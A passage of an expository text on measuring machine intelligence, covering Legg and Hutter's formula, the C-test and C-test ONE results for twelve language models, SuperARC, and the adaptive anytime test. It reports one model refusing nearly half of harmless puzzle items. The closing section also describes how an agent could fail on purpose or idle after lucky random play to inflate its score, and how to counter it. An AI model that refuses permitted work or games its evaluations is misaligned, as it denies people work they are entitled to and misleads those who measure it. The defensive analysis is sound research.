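Very simple environments make poor test items. For example, an environment that always gives the same observation and reward is a short program on many machines, but every agent earns the same reward in it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also doubt that an agent that solves every environment with complexity below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well in all of them. A highly intelligent agent that did badly in simple environments would get a low score.

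Hibbard adds that a lucky first move in a simple environment can count for more than skilful play in a hard one. Hibbard also questions the use of Occam's razor to weight environments. The razor is a reason to prefer short answers, but the environments in a test are questions. Those with longer programs are harder, so they arguably deserve more weight.

### Changing the weights

The mildest fix is to make the weights fall more slowly. Suppose the environments of k bits shared a total weight of 1/(k × (k + 1)). The weights would still add up to 1, but environments of up to 4 bits would have 80% of the total, down from 94%. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that an examiner who knows nothing about the examinee has no basis for deciding how slowly the weights should fall.

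Hibbard would leave out the simplest environments. In this version, each environment is a finite state machine, a device with a fixed number of internal states, and only machines with between L and H states count. The lower limit stops a few environments from dominating. The upper limit makes the number of environments finite, so complex ones can have more weight than simple ones.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that nobody knows how to choose the minimum. Without easy items, the test cannot measure examinees of low ability, and large environments take longer to give a reliable result. Many of the remaining complex environments would also be easy in practice. For example, an environment might have ten left-or-right choices, with only one sequence leading to the complicated part. An agent choosing at random would find that part once in 1,024 attempts on average, and otherwise see something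 very simple.

Hibbard also proved that limiting the size of environments is not enough. If all environments of the same size count equally, and none ever returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 for some action, there is another that is identical up to that point but gives 0 for the same action. The agent therefore can't use past experience to predict rewards. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, by which all optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

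A useful test therefore has to favour environments with regularities that an agent can learn. Hibbard proposed writing environments as programs of limited length in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe much of the physical world. This still requires choosing a reference machine, though it would be a familiar one.

*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) defines a "pragmatic general intelligence" that weights goals and environments by how likely they are. This is meant to better match humans and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised. A second version also accounts for the computing resources the agent uses. Goertzel adds a separate measure of how general a system is, which would identify specialised systems that a single total score might make look better than they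 are.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a good reason for such weights. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by an AIXI that started with no information about roads, even though Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

It is hard to know how likely each environment is. If environment A in the table makes up 10% of what an agent will face, the specialist scores 0.1 and the generalist 0.6. If A makes up 70%, the specialist scores 0.7 and the generalist still scores 0.6. An octopus, a surgeon and a trading program face very different environments, so a test based on what one of them faces is unfair to the other two, and a test based on an average of all three doesn't match what any of them faces.

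Alexander and Hutter address a narrower defect: an agent can earn reward by luck. They allow rewards from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward, and pair every environment with a mirror image that reverses the sign of each reward. They then construct a machine on which the shortest programs for the two always have the same length. Each program starts with a keyword that determines whether the machine reverses the rewards.

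On a symmetric machine, an environment and its mirror image have equal weight. If an agent that always presses the left button earns 0.3 in an environment, it earns −0.3 in the mirror image, and the two cancel. If the environment instead took 5 bits and its mirror image 7, the agent would keep an undeserved 0.007. Any agent that ignores its rewards therefore scores exactly zero on a symmetric machine, as does the random agent. Environments that give the same reward whatever the agent does also cancel out, so these useless test items don't affect the score.

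The drawback is that some agents have negative intelligence. An agent that seeks punishment as cleverly as another seeks reward gets the other's score with a minus sign. Alexander and Hutter compare such an agent to a person who answers every question on a true-or-false test wrongly, which takes as much knowledge as answering every question correctly. They regard the score without its sign as an equally valid measure of something different, the ability to push rewards to either extreme.

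Requiring symmetry also does little to narrow the choice of reference machine, because any machine can be made symmetric, given a suitable way of encoding the environments. A symmetric version of Hibbard's chess machine, for example, would still base nearly the whole score on chess and a reversed version of chess that rewards losing.

The most drastic option is to keep only tasks that people care about. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe such restricted tests, such as one made only of mazes or board games. The results are easy to interpret, since they measure ability at those tasks. But someone has to choose the tasks and weight them, which is what Legg and Hutter objected to in the Turing Ratio. Such a test would also favour examinees with human senses and interests.

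### Manski's objection to Occam's razor

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Dominitz and the economist Charles Manski object to the preference for simplicity itself. They welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. In their view, simplicity and complexity exist side by side throughout nature and society, since elementary particles make up galaxies and individual people make up nations.

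They also complain that "simplicity" is vague and that people mean very different things by it. They see no need for scientists to settle on one hypothesis, since scientists could give predictions under every plausible one.

The objection to picking a single environment does not apply to the formula, because it averages over all of them. The objection that simplicity is vague is partly right. Kolmogorov complexity, K, is exact once a reference machine is chosen, but two people who both favour simplicity can choose different machines and so rank the same agents differently.

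The remaining objection is that the preference for simplicity has no foundation. The best reply is that the weights don't have to express a belief about the world. Part of the preference follows from arithmetic. Hibbard notes that there are infinitely many environments, so if their weights add up to a finite total, the weights must approach zero as complexity increases. His "no free lunch" result gives another reason, since a test that weights all environments of a given size equally may give every agent the same score. An examiner can also favour short programs because they contain patterns to learn, without claiming that the universe is simple.

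Dominitz and Manski themselves cite Sterkenburg's similar defence of Occam's razor in machine learning, which justifies simplicity as a means to an end without assuming that the truth is simple. Neither argument justifies the exact weights, however, because neither requires each extra bit to halve an environment's weight.

An examiner who wants a single score has to weight the environments somehow. Dominitz and Manski's own approach to decisions begins by discarding every option that another option dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that for any agent and any rival that acts differently, some computable environment rewards the agent and punishes the rival, so this step discards no agents when all computable environments are included. Ranking agents by their worst result also fails, because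 some environments always give zero reward and every agent ties.

Legg and Hutter chose the weights partly because they considered it rational to expect simple explanations to be true. If the weights are defended only as a way to separate agents that learn from agents that don't, a high score no longer predicts success in the real world. An examiner would need separate evidence to predict that, such as how well the same agents do at real tasks.

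## Sequence tests with calculated difficulty

The C-test consists only of letter series to continue, each with a calculated difficulty, so an examiner does not have to add up rewards from infinitely many environments. Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced it in 1998, and the C stood for comprehension. C-test ONE, a successor from October 2026, uses a language model to calculate the difficulty.

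### The original C-test

In the series a, d, g, j, each letter comes three places after the one before it, so the next is m. The C-test uses items of this kind, which resemble those in an IQ test. Legg and Hutter connect the C-test with a view among psychologists that intelligence is the ability to deal with complexity. If that view is right, a test-maker who can measure the complexity of a problem can grade its difficulty without trying it out on anyone.

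In the C-test, programs for a simplified universal computer generate the series. To rate the difficulty of a series, the test-maker searches the possible programs for the one that prints it with the lowest combined measure of length and running time, as in Levin's Kt.

Running time complicates the choice of reference machine. If a second machine takes ten times as many steps as the first, the logarithm of the running time rises by about 3.3 bits for every program. But if it takes the square of the number of steps, the logarithm rises by about 10 bits for a program of 1,000 steps and about 20 bits for one of a million, so the difference has no fixed limit. Legg and Hutter point out that Kt therefore needs the extra assumption that the machines can simulate each other in linear time.

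A series also needs a single defensible answer. The C-test includes a series only if it is "unquestionable", meaning no program of similar length prints the same terms but continues differently. The series a, b, c, a passes because every short program that prints it continues with b. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because "print the nth letter n times" gives c next, while "print a once, then each later letter twice" gives d. These programs are about equally long, so the series would need a sixth letter to rule one out.

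This partly answers an old complaint about series puzzles, that some rule can justify any continuation. Other continuations are still possible, but the test-maker can show that they need more complex rules. How much more complex depends on the reference machine, and the original one had no built-in knowledge of the world. Most English speakers would continue m, t, w, t, f with s, for Saturday. A program for the C-test's computer would have to spell out the letters one by one, so the series would get a high difficulty or fail to qualify.

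### A language model as the reference machine

In C-test ONE, the reference machine is a language model and the programs are descriptions in ordinary English, such as "the kings and queens of England". A description no longer has to explain what most educated people already know.

The test measures a description by how improbable the model finds it. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The cost is

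cost = −(log₂ P₁ + log₂ P₂ + … + log₂ Pₙ)

where P₁ is the probability of the first token, P₂ that of the second, and so on. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10 bits. If all of the roughly 100,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary were equally likely, each would cost about 17 bits, so common phrases come out much cheaper than a plain count of tokens would suggest.

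The difficulty of an item is then

difficulty = the smallest value of (cost of a description, given the terms shown + log₂ of the tokens used to work out the answer)

The minimum is taken over all descriptions that lead the reference machine to the right continuation. Because the machine is given the opening terms, a description only has to supply what they leave out. For a series such as 1, 2, 3, the machine needs no description, so the value depends only on the running time, which contributes 8 bits for 256 tokens.

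One of Hernández-Orallo's items alternates between Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week, beginning "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The 13 opening terms include sweet, sour, salty and bitter but not the fifth taste, umami. The reference machine was Qwen3-14B, an open model with about 14 billion parameters. Without a hint, it continued the stars and days correctly but returned to "sweet" after "bitter", since only four tastes had appeared. The hint "basic tastes" (30.8 bits) didn't help, but "5 basic tastes" (31.6 bits) made the model add umami. The run took 1,184 tokens, whose base-2 logarithm is 10.2, so the difficulty is 31.6 + 10.2 = 41.8 bits.

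That figure is an upper bound, because a shorter, untried hint might also have worked. For another item, Hernández-Orallo says that two untried hints, each one or two bits shorter, quite possibly would have worked.

### How an item gets into the test

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, writes the rules. Each request specifies a theme, how many facts to recall and how many operations to perform on them. The number of facts roughly corresponds to what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, the use of knowledge, and the number of operations to fluid intelligence, the handling of new problems. Each rule then has to pass three checks.

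1. **Validation.** Gemini runs the rule from scratch three times, and at least two runs must agree on every term. A second set of runs must then produce the same series. Of the 151 rules, 107 passed.
2. **A search for rivals.** Gemini rewrites the rule in several ways, to find a cheap version, and also writes rival rules that match the opening terms and then diverge. If a rival costs too little, the test shows more terms and tries again. With Qwen3-14B calculating the costs, 71 items passed.
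3. **Certification.** The reference machine itself must continue the series correctly, usually for 20 terms, from some description other than a list of the answers. Qwen3-14B managed this for 51 items.

In the second check, every rival's description must be longer than the rule's by a margin, measured in bits. The margin is the length of the shortest way to write an exception, such as "and then something else". Without it, the rule plus one exception could count against every item. For Qwen3-14B the margin is 20.6 bits. The shortest full description of the Michelin series is 131.5 bits, so the item fails if any rival is 152.1 bits or shorter. After five terms, a rule that repeats them is 138.9 bits, which is too short. After 13 terms, the shortest rival is 165.0 bits, and the item passes.

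The definition of an unquestionable item covers every possible rival, but the search checks only those that Gemini generates, plus a few standard ones such as repetition, so it missed some. One item reads "1 mary, 2 had, 3 a, 4 little, 5 lamb", and the official answer goes back to "mary". The models that took the test continued the nursery rhyme instead, as most people would, and were marked wrong. After the test, Hernández-Orallo found three such items among the 51. Removing them strengthens the correlation between difficulty and success, but removing items on which the models' answers differed from the key was likely to have that effect.

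The Michelin item has a similar weakness, though it is not one of the three. Someone who learned at school that there are four tastes would continue with "sweet", and all 13 terms are consistent with that answer. Hernández-Orallo suggests catching such cases by treating the reference machine's unaided answer as a rival. Qwen3-14B's unaided answer to this item was "sweet".

### Twelve models take the test

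The models tested ranged from two small open models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, to GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. Each model received the opening terms and had to give the next five, with three attempts per item. An attempt counted only if all five terms were right.

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
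|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67), where −1 would mean that every harder item had a lower success rate. This correlation is the best evidence for the method because the difficulties were calculated using Qwen3-14B, not from the twelve models' answers.

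The correlation of −0.79 is weaker evidence for the particular formula. Leaving out the running time changes the correlation only to −0.78, because even a million tokens would add just 20 bits. Counting only the bits needed for the opening terms, and ignoring the rule, gives −0.68, and with 51 items the difference from −0.79 could be due to chance. Hernández-Orallo keeps the running time for theoretical reasons and expects it to matter more in tasks that require an agent to reason for longer.

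Each model's ability is the difficulty at which a curve fitted to its results crosses 50%. That ability is about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. This method gives a single score without hand-chosen item weights, although the mix of items still affects the fit.

Ten of the twelve models also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was +0.76, so a small set of machine-written puzzles put the models in roughly the same order as a large collection of other tests. The ordinary correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of the ranks, was +0.87. With only ten models, its interval is wide, from +0.53 to +0.97.

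Some of the scores also need careful interpretation. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of its 213 attempts on the 71 unquestionable items, perhaps because its safety filters classified odd strings of text as attempts to get around them. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused requests to another model, which supplied about two fifths of the answers, so the score listed for Fable is the combined score of two models. GPT-5 nano ran out of tokens before answering on 73 attempts, and those count as failures too.

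### Items above the strongest model

GPT-5.6 Sol is the strongest of the twelve models, and its fitted success rate falls below one third at a difficulty of 190 bits. The hardest certified item has a difficulty of 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between these two difficulties a "supra-intelligence window". It contains items that GPT-5.6 Sol should mostly fail but a better model could solve.

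Only ten items lie in that range. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 27% of its attempts at them and solved two of the ten on most attempts. With so few items, the 95% interval for the share of such items it can solve runs from 3% to 56%, so the results do not rule out that it could solve half. The evidence is somewhat firmer for the six strongest models, because there were seven items that none of them solved on most attempts.

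Two of the ten are probably easier than their calculated difficulty suggests. Their descriptions spell out lists, such as the days of the week and the three little pigs' building materials, and the six strongest models got 78% and 61% of their attempts right. A longer search for descriptions had already lowered the calculated difficulty of both.

Another item, at 201 bits, uses two numbers, which start at 1 and 3. Each step prints the chemical symbol for the smaller number and then doubles that number, wrapping round at 118, the number of known elements. The series begins with hydrogen, helium, lithium and beryllium, then skips boron. GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the doubling and the wrapping but followed only one number, and it failed all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 5, which has a lower ability score, got all three right. It may not have needed the whole rule, since the 60 terms shown were enough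 to reveal that the series repeats in blocks.

Nobody solved an item about snooker balls, which had a calculated difficulty of 303 bits. Each term is a colour and a number, and the fourth is "brown 71". Brown is worth 4 points. The rule multiplies that by the term's position, 4, to get 16, squares it to get 256, adds up the digits to get 13, adds the position to get 17, and reverses the digits to get 71. If the result is even, the rule halves it. Nearly all the models continued the colours correctly but got the numbers wrong.

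The snooker item is hard because solving it means guessing an arbitrary chain of arithmetic. The 60 opening terms reduce the description length by only 12 bits, so they give almost no clue to the rule. An intelligent agent might reasonably give up, and a model that could solve such items would not necessarily be better at finding the more orderly patterns that scientists look for.

At the extreme, a short rule could leave no visible pattern. One line can specify a cipher and its key, but the output will look random to anyone without the key. Such an item would be fairly easy by Kt, since a blind search through short programs would find the rule, but an examinee looking for patterns would find none. The current test excludes most of these items by accident, because Qwen3-14B cannot compute a cipher unaided and so cannot certify them.

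### Can a weak examiner grade a stronger examinee?

Tests written by people become useless once machines can solve every problem their writers can think of. C-test ONE is meant to avoid this problem, because following a rule is much easier than discovering it. Qwen3-14B can work out the next terms when given the snooker rule, but far stronger models could not find the rule from the terms alone.

Qwen3-14B is only part of the examiner, though. Gemini 3.6 Flash writes the rules and their rivals, runs the rules and marks the answers. It also took the test, and its measured ability was 140 bits, against about 160 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hernández-Orallo found little sign that its other roles had inflated its score. But the experiment only shows that a weak model can set hard questions with help from a fairly strong one, not that it could do so alone.

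The reference machine also has to be able to follow the rules. Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other open models, Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3-8B.

| Reference machine | Items certified | Correlation of difficulty with success | Hardest item | GPT-5.6 Sol falls below one third at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | −0.79 | 380 bits | 190 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | −0.72 | 187 bits | 178 bits |
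| Qwen3-8B | 32 | −0.53 | 190 bits | 283 bits |

With Qwen3-8B as the reference machine, the fitted curve for GPT-5.6 Sol does not fall below one third until far beyond the hardest item, so the test has no items that the model should fail. With Phi-4-reasoning, the range is only 9 bits. All ten items above 190 bits on the Qwen3-14B scale depend on that one machine. A reference machine can therefore be weaker than the model it tests, but there is apparently a limit to how much weaker, and Hernández-Orallo expects that testing better models will take a "staircase" of reference machines.

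An item's difficulty can differ greatly between machines. The series that begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5 consists of month names spelled backwards and cut to three letters, with a number added. Qwen3-14B needed only the hint "Month names reversed", so the difficulty was 50 bits. The other two models needed the full rule, and the difficulty was 114 bits for Qwen3-8B and 128 for Phi-4-reasoning.

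The twelve examinees ranked in nearly the same order with all three reference machines, and rank correlations between the machines ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. This is somewhat reassuring, because the choice of reference machine can reverse a ranking under Legg and Hutter's formula. But all three machines are language models trained on human text, and two belong to the same family. The order might be different with a machine that had a very different background.

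Reading the scores as amounts of computing raises another problem. In theory, each extra bit of difficulty doubles the time a blind search needs. But abilities on the Qwen3-8B scale were about 1.46 times those on the Qwen3-14B scale, so a gain of 10 bits on the 14B scale is a gain of 14.6 bits on the 8B scale. The same improvement therefore corresponds to about 1,000 times more searching on the first scale and about 25,000 times more on the second. Hernández-Orallo compares the scales to kelvin and Rankine, two temperature scales that share a zero but differ in the size of the unit. If so, an examiner could say that one model's ability is twice another's, but still wouldn't know how much computing a bit represents.

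If future models train on the published items, an examiner can generate new ones inexpensively. Hernández-Orallo estimates that building 100 valid items takes about 140 dollars in calls to Gemini, plus some 130 hours on one modest graphics processor if all three reference machines are used.

### No people, one culture and no actions

Hernández-Orallo ran no experiments on people or animals for C-test ONE and used no data from them, so nobody knows where a person would fall on its scale. Most people would surely fail the snooker item, and most would solve the Michelin item, but the test cannot yet show whether a model is above or below human level.

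Testing people fairly would also be hard. The items are in English, and many of them draw on Western culture, including the British peerage, the order in which American states joined the Union, *Jabberwocky* and the Gettysburg Address. A brilliant person from another culture would do badly, and a chimpanzee could not take the test at all. Hernández-Orallo replies that an examiner can switch to another language and culture by changing the models that generate the items and calculate their difficulty. That would produce a series of local tests, and researchers would have to show that their scores agree before putting them on the same scale.

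The original C-test came closer to favouring nobody, since it required only knowledge of the alphabet. The newer test is less neutral so that its difficulty ratings match what is hard for educated people and for models trained on their writing. This is reasonable for comparing language models with each other, but not for comparing a language model with an animal such as an octopus.

Both versions are also passive tests, limited to continuing sequences, so they don't measure planning. Hernández-Orallo wants to extend the method to small games, where difficulty would be the complexity of a good strategy. An elaborate game with a trivial winning strategy would then count as easy, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the complexity of the game itself.

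### SuperARC and the dispute over knowledge

SuperARC, which Alberto Hernández-Espinosa, Hector Zenil and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, also uses sequences of increasing complexity, but it is meant to exclude human knowledge. King's College London described it in a 2025 announcement, *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*, as free of the human-focused assumptions in other tests.

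In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil says the test assesses abstraction (compressing data into its essential features) and prediction. He regards compression as the core of science. Astronomers, for example, replaced long lists of planetary positions with a few laws. He defines a superintelligent system as one that would be flawless at finding such laws wherever they exist.

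Language models did poorly on more complex sequences, and some newer models did worse than older ones. Zenil concludes that the models recombine material from their training data, and that their developers have tuned them to do well on tests built around human abilities.

Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC has a fixed list of sequences, most of them strings of 0s and 1s, so a developer could train on it. He also objects that it does not check for rival rules, so a sequence may have more than one good continuation. He is not surprised that models asked for the rule behind a string of 0s and 1s mostly answered with the equivalent of "print the sequence".

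For a short string, "print the sequence" can be the best answer. Almost any English rule for 01101001 would be longer than the string. C-test ONE excludes these cases because the true rule's rivals include a program that lists the terms shown and then continues in some other way. The true rule must be shorter than this listing by the full margin, which is 20.6 bits for Qwen3-14B. On a test without that requirement, a model may answer "print the sequence" because it failed to find a pattern or because there was no pattern worth finding.

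Results on the two tests also differ in what they show about recent progress. Models that do well on Epoch's index generally also have higher ability scores on C-test ONE, which used newly written items. This is evidence that their benchmark results don't come only from tuning, but it isn't conclusive, because C-test ONE and many benchmarks both reward knowledge of human culture.

Zenil's conclusion that the models cannot do anything new is harder to defend. The same article opens with Liam Price, an amateur who used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős. The main logical idea came from the model. Zenil's explanation is that such systems now combine language models with symbolic reasoning, though he also says that pattern matching on large amounts of data has taken them further than he expected. Either way, a system can do badly on SuperARC and still produce new mathematics.

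His complaint about human-centred tests has more force. He made it about the ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pictures, a few months before C-test ONE appeared, but it applies at least as well to C-test ONE's questions about nursery rhymes and peerages. Hernández-Orallo's answer is that general intelligence includes using what one already knows. Both positions are reasonable, and they suit different examinees. C-test ONE has better evidence for grading language models, because its calculated difficulties predict which items they fail. An examiner comparing agents that share no culture would do better to start with something like SuperARC's bare strings and add the check for rival rules.

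## An interactive test that adapts and can stop at any time

In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an interactive alternative to sequence tests. They called it the anytime test because an examiner can stop it at any moment and still get an estimate. They compared it to a random collection of video games in which the player gets short turns at easy games first and, after doing well, longer turns at harder ones.

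Their starting point was Legg and Hutter's formula, whose unworkable parts they replaced one at a time.

### Repairing the formula

The formula contains two infinite sums, one over environments and one over the rounds within each environment. A test could make both finite by drawing a fixed number of environments at random and stopping each after a fixed number of rounds. But under the original weights, an environment with a one-bit program would turn up in half the draws. If repeats were banned, the sample would be little more than a list of environments in order of increasing complexity. This is one reason the final test chooses each environment based on the agent's earlier results.

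The next fault is in the measure of complexity. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and a short program can take a very long time to respond, so an examinee might wait hours for each reward. Levin's Kt charges for running time, but an environment never finishes running. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore charge for the slowest single response:

Kt_max = the smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of the longest response time in the first n rounds)

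An environment with a 12-bit program whose slowest response takes 1,024 steps has a complexity of 12 + 10 = 22. The limit of n rounds is necessary because some environments keep getting slower. For example, if the reward depends on whether the round number is prime, the calculation takes longer as the numbers grow. Without a limit, the complexity would be infinite.

Many environments are also useless as test items because the agent's actions don't affect its rewards. Legg and Hutter's rules allow, for example, an environment that gives a reward of 1 after the first action and 0 after every later one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept only reward-sensitive environments, in which at least two courses of action over the next n rounds lead to different total rewards, whatever the agent has done so far.

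An environment can be reward-sensitive even if an agent that goes through the wrong door is stuck in a poorer part of it for good, as long as the agent's actions there still affect its reward. Draughts is not reward-sensitive, because a player can reach positions in which every move loses. Changing the scoring would fix this, for instance by making a loss after 45 moves score higher than a loss after 25.

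This condition makes testing more efficient, but it also removes anything like death from the test. Two agents that differ only in how carefully they avoid fatal mistakes would get the same score, even though that difference could matter more than any other outside the test.

### Balanced rewards and averages

When all rewards are positive, an agent can do well just by acting fast. *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* (Hernández-Orallo, 2009) gives the example of a ball that alternates between two cells, with a reward of 0.1 for pressing the matching button. One robot always presses the first button, three times a second. It is right half the time and collects 4.5 in 30 seconds. Another robot presses one of three buttons at random, ten times a second. It is right only a third of the time but collects 10 in the same period.

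Dividing by the number of actions puts the robots in the right order, with 0.05 for the first and about 0.033 for the second. This averaging doesn't work with Legg and Hutter's formula, which limits the total reward in each environment to 1. Every agent's average would shrink toward zero, and after 1,000 rounds it could be at most 0.001. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe remove the limit on the total and instead limit each reward to between −1 and 1.

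They also require each environment to be balanced, meaning that a random agent averages 0 in the long run. A score above 0 then shows that the agent did better than chance. In one of their examples, a white ball and a black ball lie in two of three cells. Pressing the button under the white ball earns 1, under the black ball −1, and under the empty cell 0. Four arrangements are equally likely.

| Arrangement | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
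|---|---|---|---|
| empty, white, black | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| empty, black, white | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| white, empty, black | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| white, black, empty | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

An agent that presses buttons at random gets an average reward of 0, and one that always follows the white ball gets an average of 1. Animals can be tested with negative rewards without being punished. An ape, for example, could get nothing for a reward near −1, one piece of fruit for a reward near 0 and two pieces for a reward near 1.

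In the table, an agent that always presses button 1 averages 0.5 without looking at the balls. Balance protects against random behaviour but not against a fixed habit that happens to suit the environment. Alexander and Hutter's mirror-image environments would cancel out such habits, but the two researchers left applying this idea to the anytime test for future work.

A complex environment takes more rounds to learn than a simple one, so even a highly intelligent agent may look random if it has too little time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe first considered multiplying each score by a correction for complexity and testing time, but they expected any particular correction to be "a source of permanent discussion". Instead they made the test adaptive, so that agents generally get more time in harder environments.

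### The algorithm

The examiner chooses a class of environments and a way to calculate their complexity, for which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe recommend Kt_max. The test then runs as follows:

1. Set the total score to 0, the complexity level to 1 and the time slot to one microsecond. Start an empty list of used environments.
2. Look for a balanced, reward-sensitive environment that is not on the list and whose complexity is between the current level minus 1 and the current level.
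3. If there is none, raise the level by 1 and look again.
4. Let the agent act in the environment until the time slot ends, and calculate its average reward, R.
5. Add R to the total score.
6. Change the level: new level = level + level × R/2.
7. Lengthen the slot by half: new slot = slot + slot/2.
8. Add the environment to the list.
9. If testing time remains, go back to step 2. Otherwise, divide the total score by the number of environments used. The result is the agent's score.

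The table shows four rounds of a test, starting at level 4 with a 60-second slot. The average leaves out any earlier rounds, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Level | Range of complexity | Slot | Reward | Next level | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.0–4.0 | 60 s | 0.8 | 5.6 | 0.80 |
| 5.6 | 4.6–5.6 | 90 s | −0.5 | 4.2 | 0.15 |
| 4.2 | 3.2–4.2 | 135 s | 0.6 | 5.46 | 0.30 |
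| 5.46 | 4.46–5.46 | 202.5 s | 0.2 | about 6.0 | 0.275 |

In the first row, the level rises by half the reward times the current level, 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, to reach 5.6. In the second, it changes by −0.25 × 5.6 = −1.4 and falls to 4.2. A perfect reward of 1 multiplies the level by 1.5, and the worst possible reward halves it. The time slot gets longer whatever the agent does.

A higher level allows harder environments but does not guarantee them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment that behaves without pattern for 1,000 rounds and then repeats those rounds forever. Its program is long because it has to list all 1,000 rounds, yet an agent with a good memory would find the repetition easy. Another environment uses a complicated formula in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, but gives the same observation and reward in all other rounds, so the agent rarely encounters the formula.

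### How speed affects the score

The earliest time slots are far too short for a person. Each slot is 1.5 times as long as the one before, so it takes 35 rounds to get from one microsecond to more than a second. Someone who needs a second to act does nothing in those rounds and gets a 0 for each. Together they take less than three seconds, so the person would hardly notice them, but all 35 zeros count toward the average.

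After 51 rounds, which take about 32 minutes, the best possible score for this person is 16/51, or about 0.31. Raising the maximum to 0.5 would take 70 rounds and make the test last 49 days. A program that can act within a microsecond does not have this handicap.

The zeros also use up the easiest environments. A reward of 0 leaves the level unchanged, but the test cannot repeat an environment, so it moves up a level when the current one has none left. Only 30 strings have one to four bits (2 + 4 + 8 + 16), so even if all of them were valid environments, the level would have reached at least 5 before the person's first move.

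The penalty for slowness grows only with the logarithm of the response time. An agent ten times slower than another gets about six more zeros, and one a thousand times slower gets about 17 more. The zeros matter less as the number of rounds increases, which is why Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that speed counts for less in a longer test. But each round takes 50% longer than the one before, so the effect of speed fades slowly.

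Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow an examiner who knows that the examinee is a person to start with slots of one second. However, they also object to setting up a test differently for different examinees, because the results would not be comparable. This objection also applies to the starting slot, because a person's score from a test that began at one second leaves out the zeros that a slow program would have received in the standard version.

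Researchers disagree about whether speed should count at all. Psychologists usually separate tests of speed from tests of what someone can do without time pressure, and they treat intelligence tests as the second kind, partly because a dull person seems unable to solve many hard problems even with unlimited time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that ignoring time lets exhaustive search count as intelligent, which makes an intelligent machine look easier to build than it is. They also consider an agent more adaptable if it quickly finds a reasonable action and improves on it when given more time.

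Their argument about exhaustive search is good, but it concerns time spent thinking, which can be very different from what the test measures, the time until the agent acts. In 2013 Dowe and Hernández-Orallo gave the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose slow means of communication would have hindered him severely in a conventional test. The anytime test would have hindered him too, unless the interface could make up for the delay.

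Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also provide a version of the test that counts actions instead of seconds. The agent gets one action in the first environment, and the number then grows by half each round, rounded up: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 18, 27. A person can act from the first round, and two agents that make the same moves get the same score however long they take. However, a slow agent can make the test extremely long, and the test no longer penalizes exhaustive search.

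They suggest giving an unknown agent both the timed version and the version that counts only actions. An agent that does badly on the first but well on the second is probably intelligent but slow. Reporting ability and speed as two numbers would avoid having to combine them, but would give up the single scale.

*A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* (Gavane, 2014) instead builds time into the definition of intelligence. The environment can change at any step of the agent's computation, whereas in the anytime test it waits while the agent thinks. The score therefore depends partly on how much the agent can compute in parallel. This makes the task more like driving a car than playing chess, but it moves further from the idea that the same mind on a slower computer is equally intelligent.

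### Failing on purpose and stopping early

An agent could cheat on an adaptive test by doing badly on purpose to keep the environments easy. Suppose the level fell by a fixed amount after any negative reward, however small. An agent could earn nearly 1 in an easy environment, earn −0.01 in the next one to bring the level back down, and then earn nearly 1 again. It would average about 0.5 without attempting anything difficult.

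Making the change proportional to the reward makes this trick less effective. A reward of 1 multiplies the level by 1.5, and to undo that the agent has to accept a reward of about −0.67, so its average over the two rounds is about 0.17. The ban on repeated environments also helps because it stops the agent from memorising one easy task and gradually uses up the other easy ones.

These rules reduce the benefit of failing deliberately, but the agent still ends up with a positive score. There are also many moderately complex environments, so a capable agent could keep using this strategy throughout a short test without running out of them.

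An agent can also cheat by acting quickly and at random until its average reward happens to be positive, then doing nothing for the rest of the slot. According to Hernández-Orallo, if every reward is either 1 or −1, such an agent can expect to finish with an average of about 0.58, even though the environment is balanced.

The remedy is to ignore more of the agent's recent rewards the longer it stays idle. The examiner averages only the first n* rewards, where

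n* = n × (time of the last action / total time), rounded down

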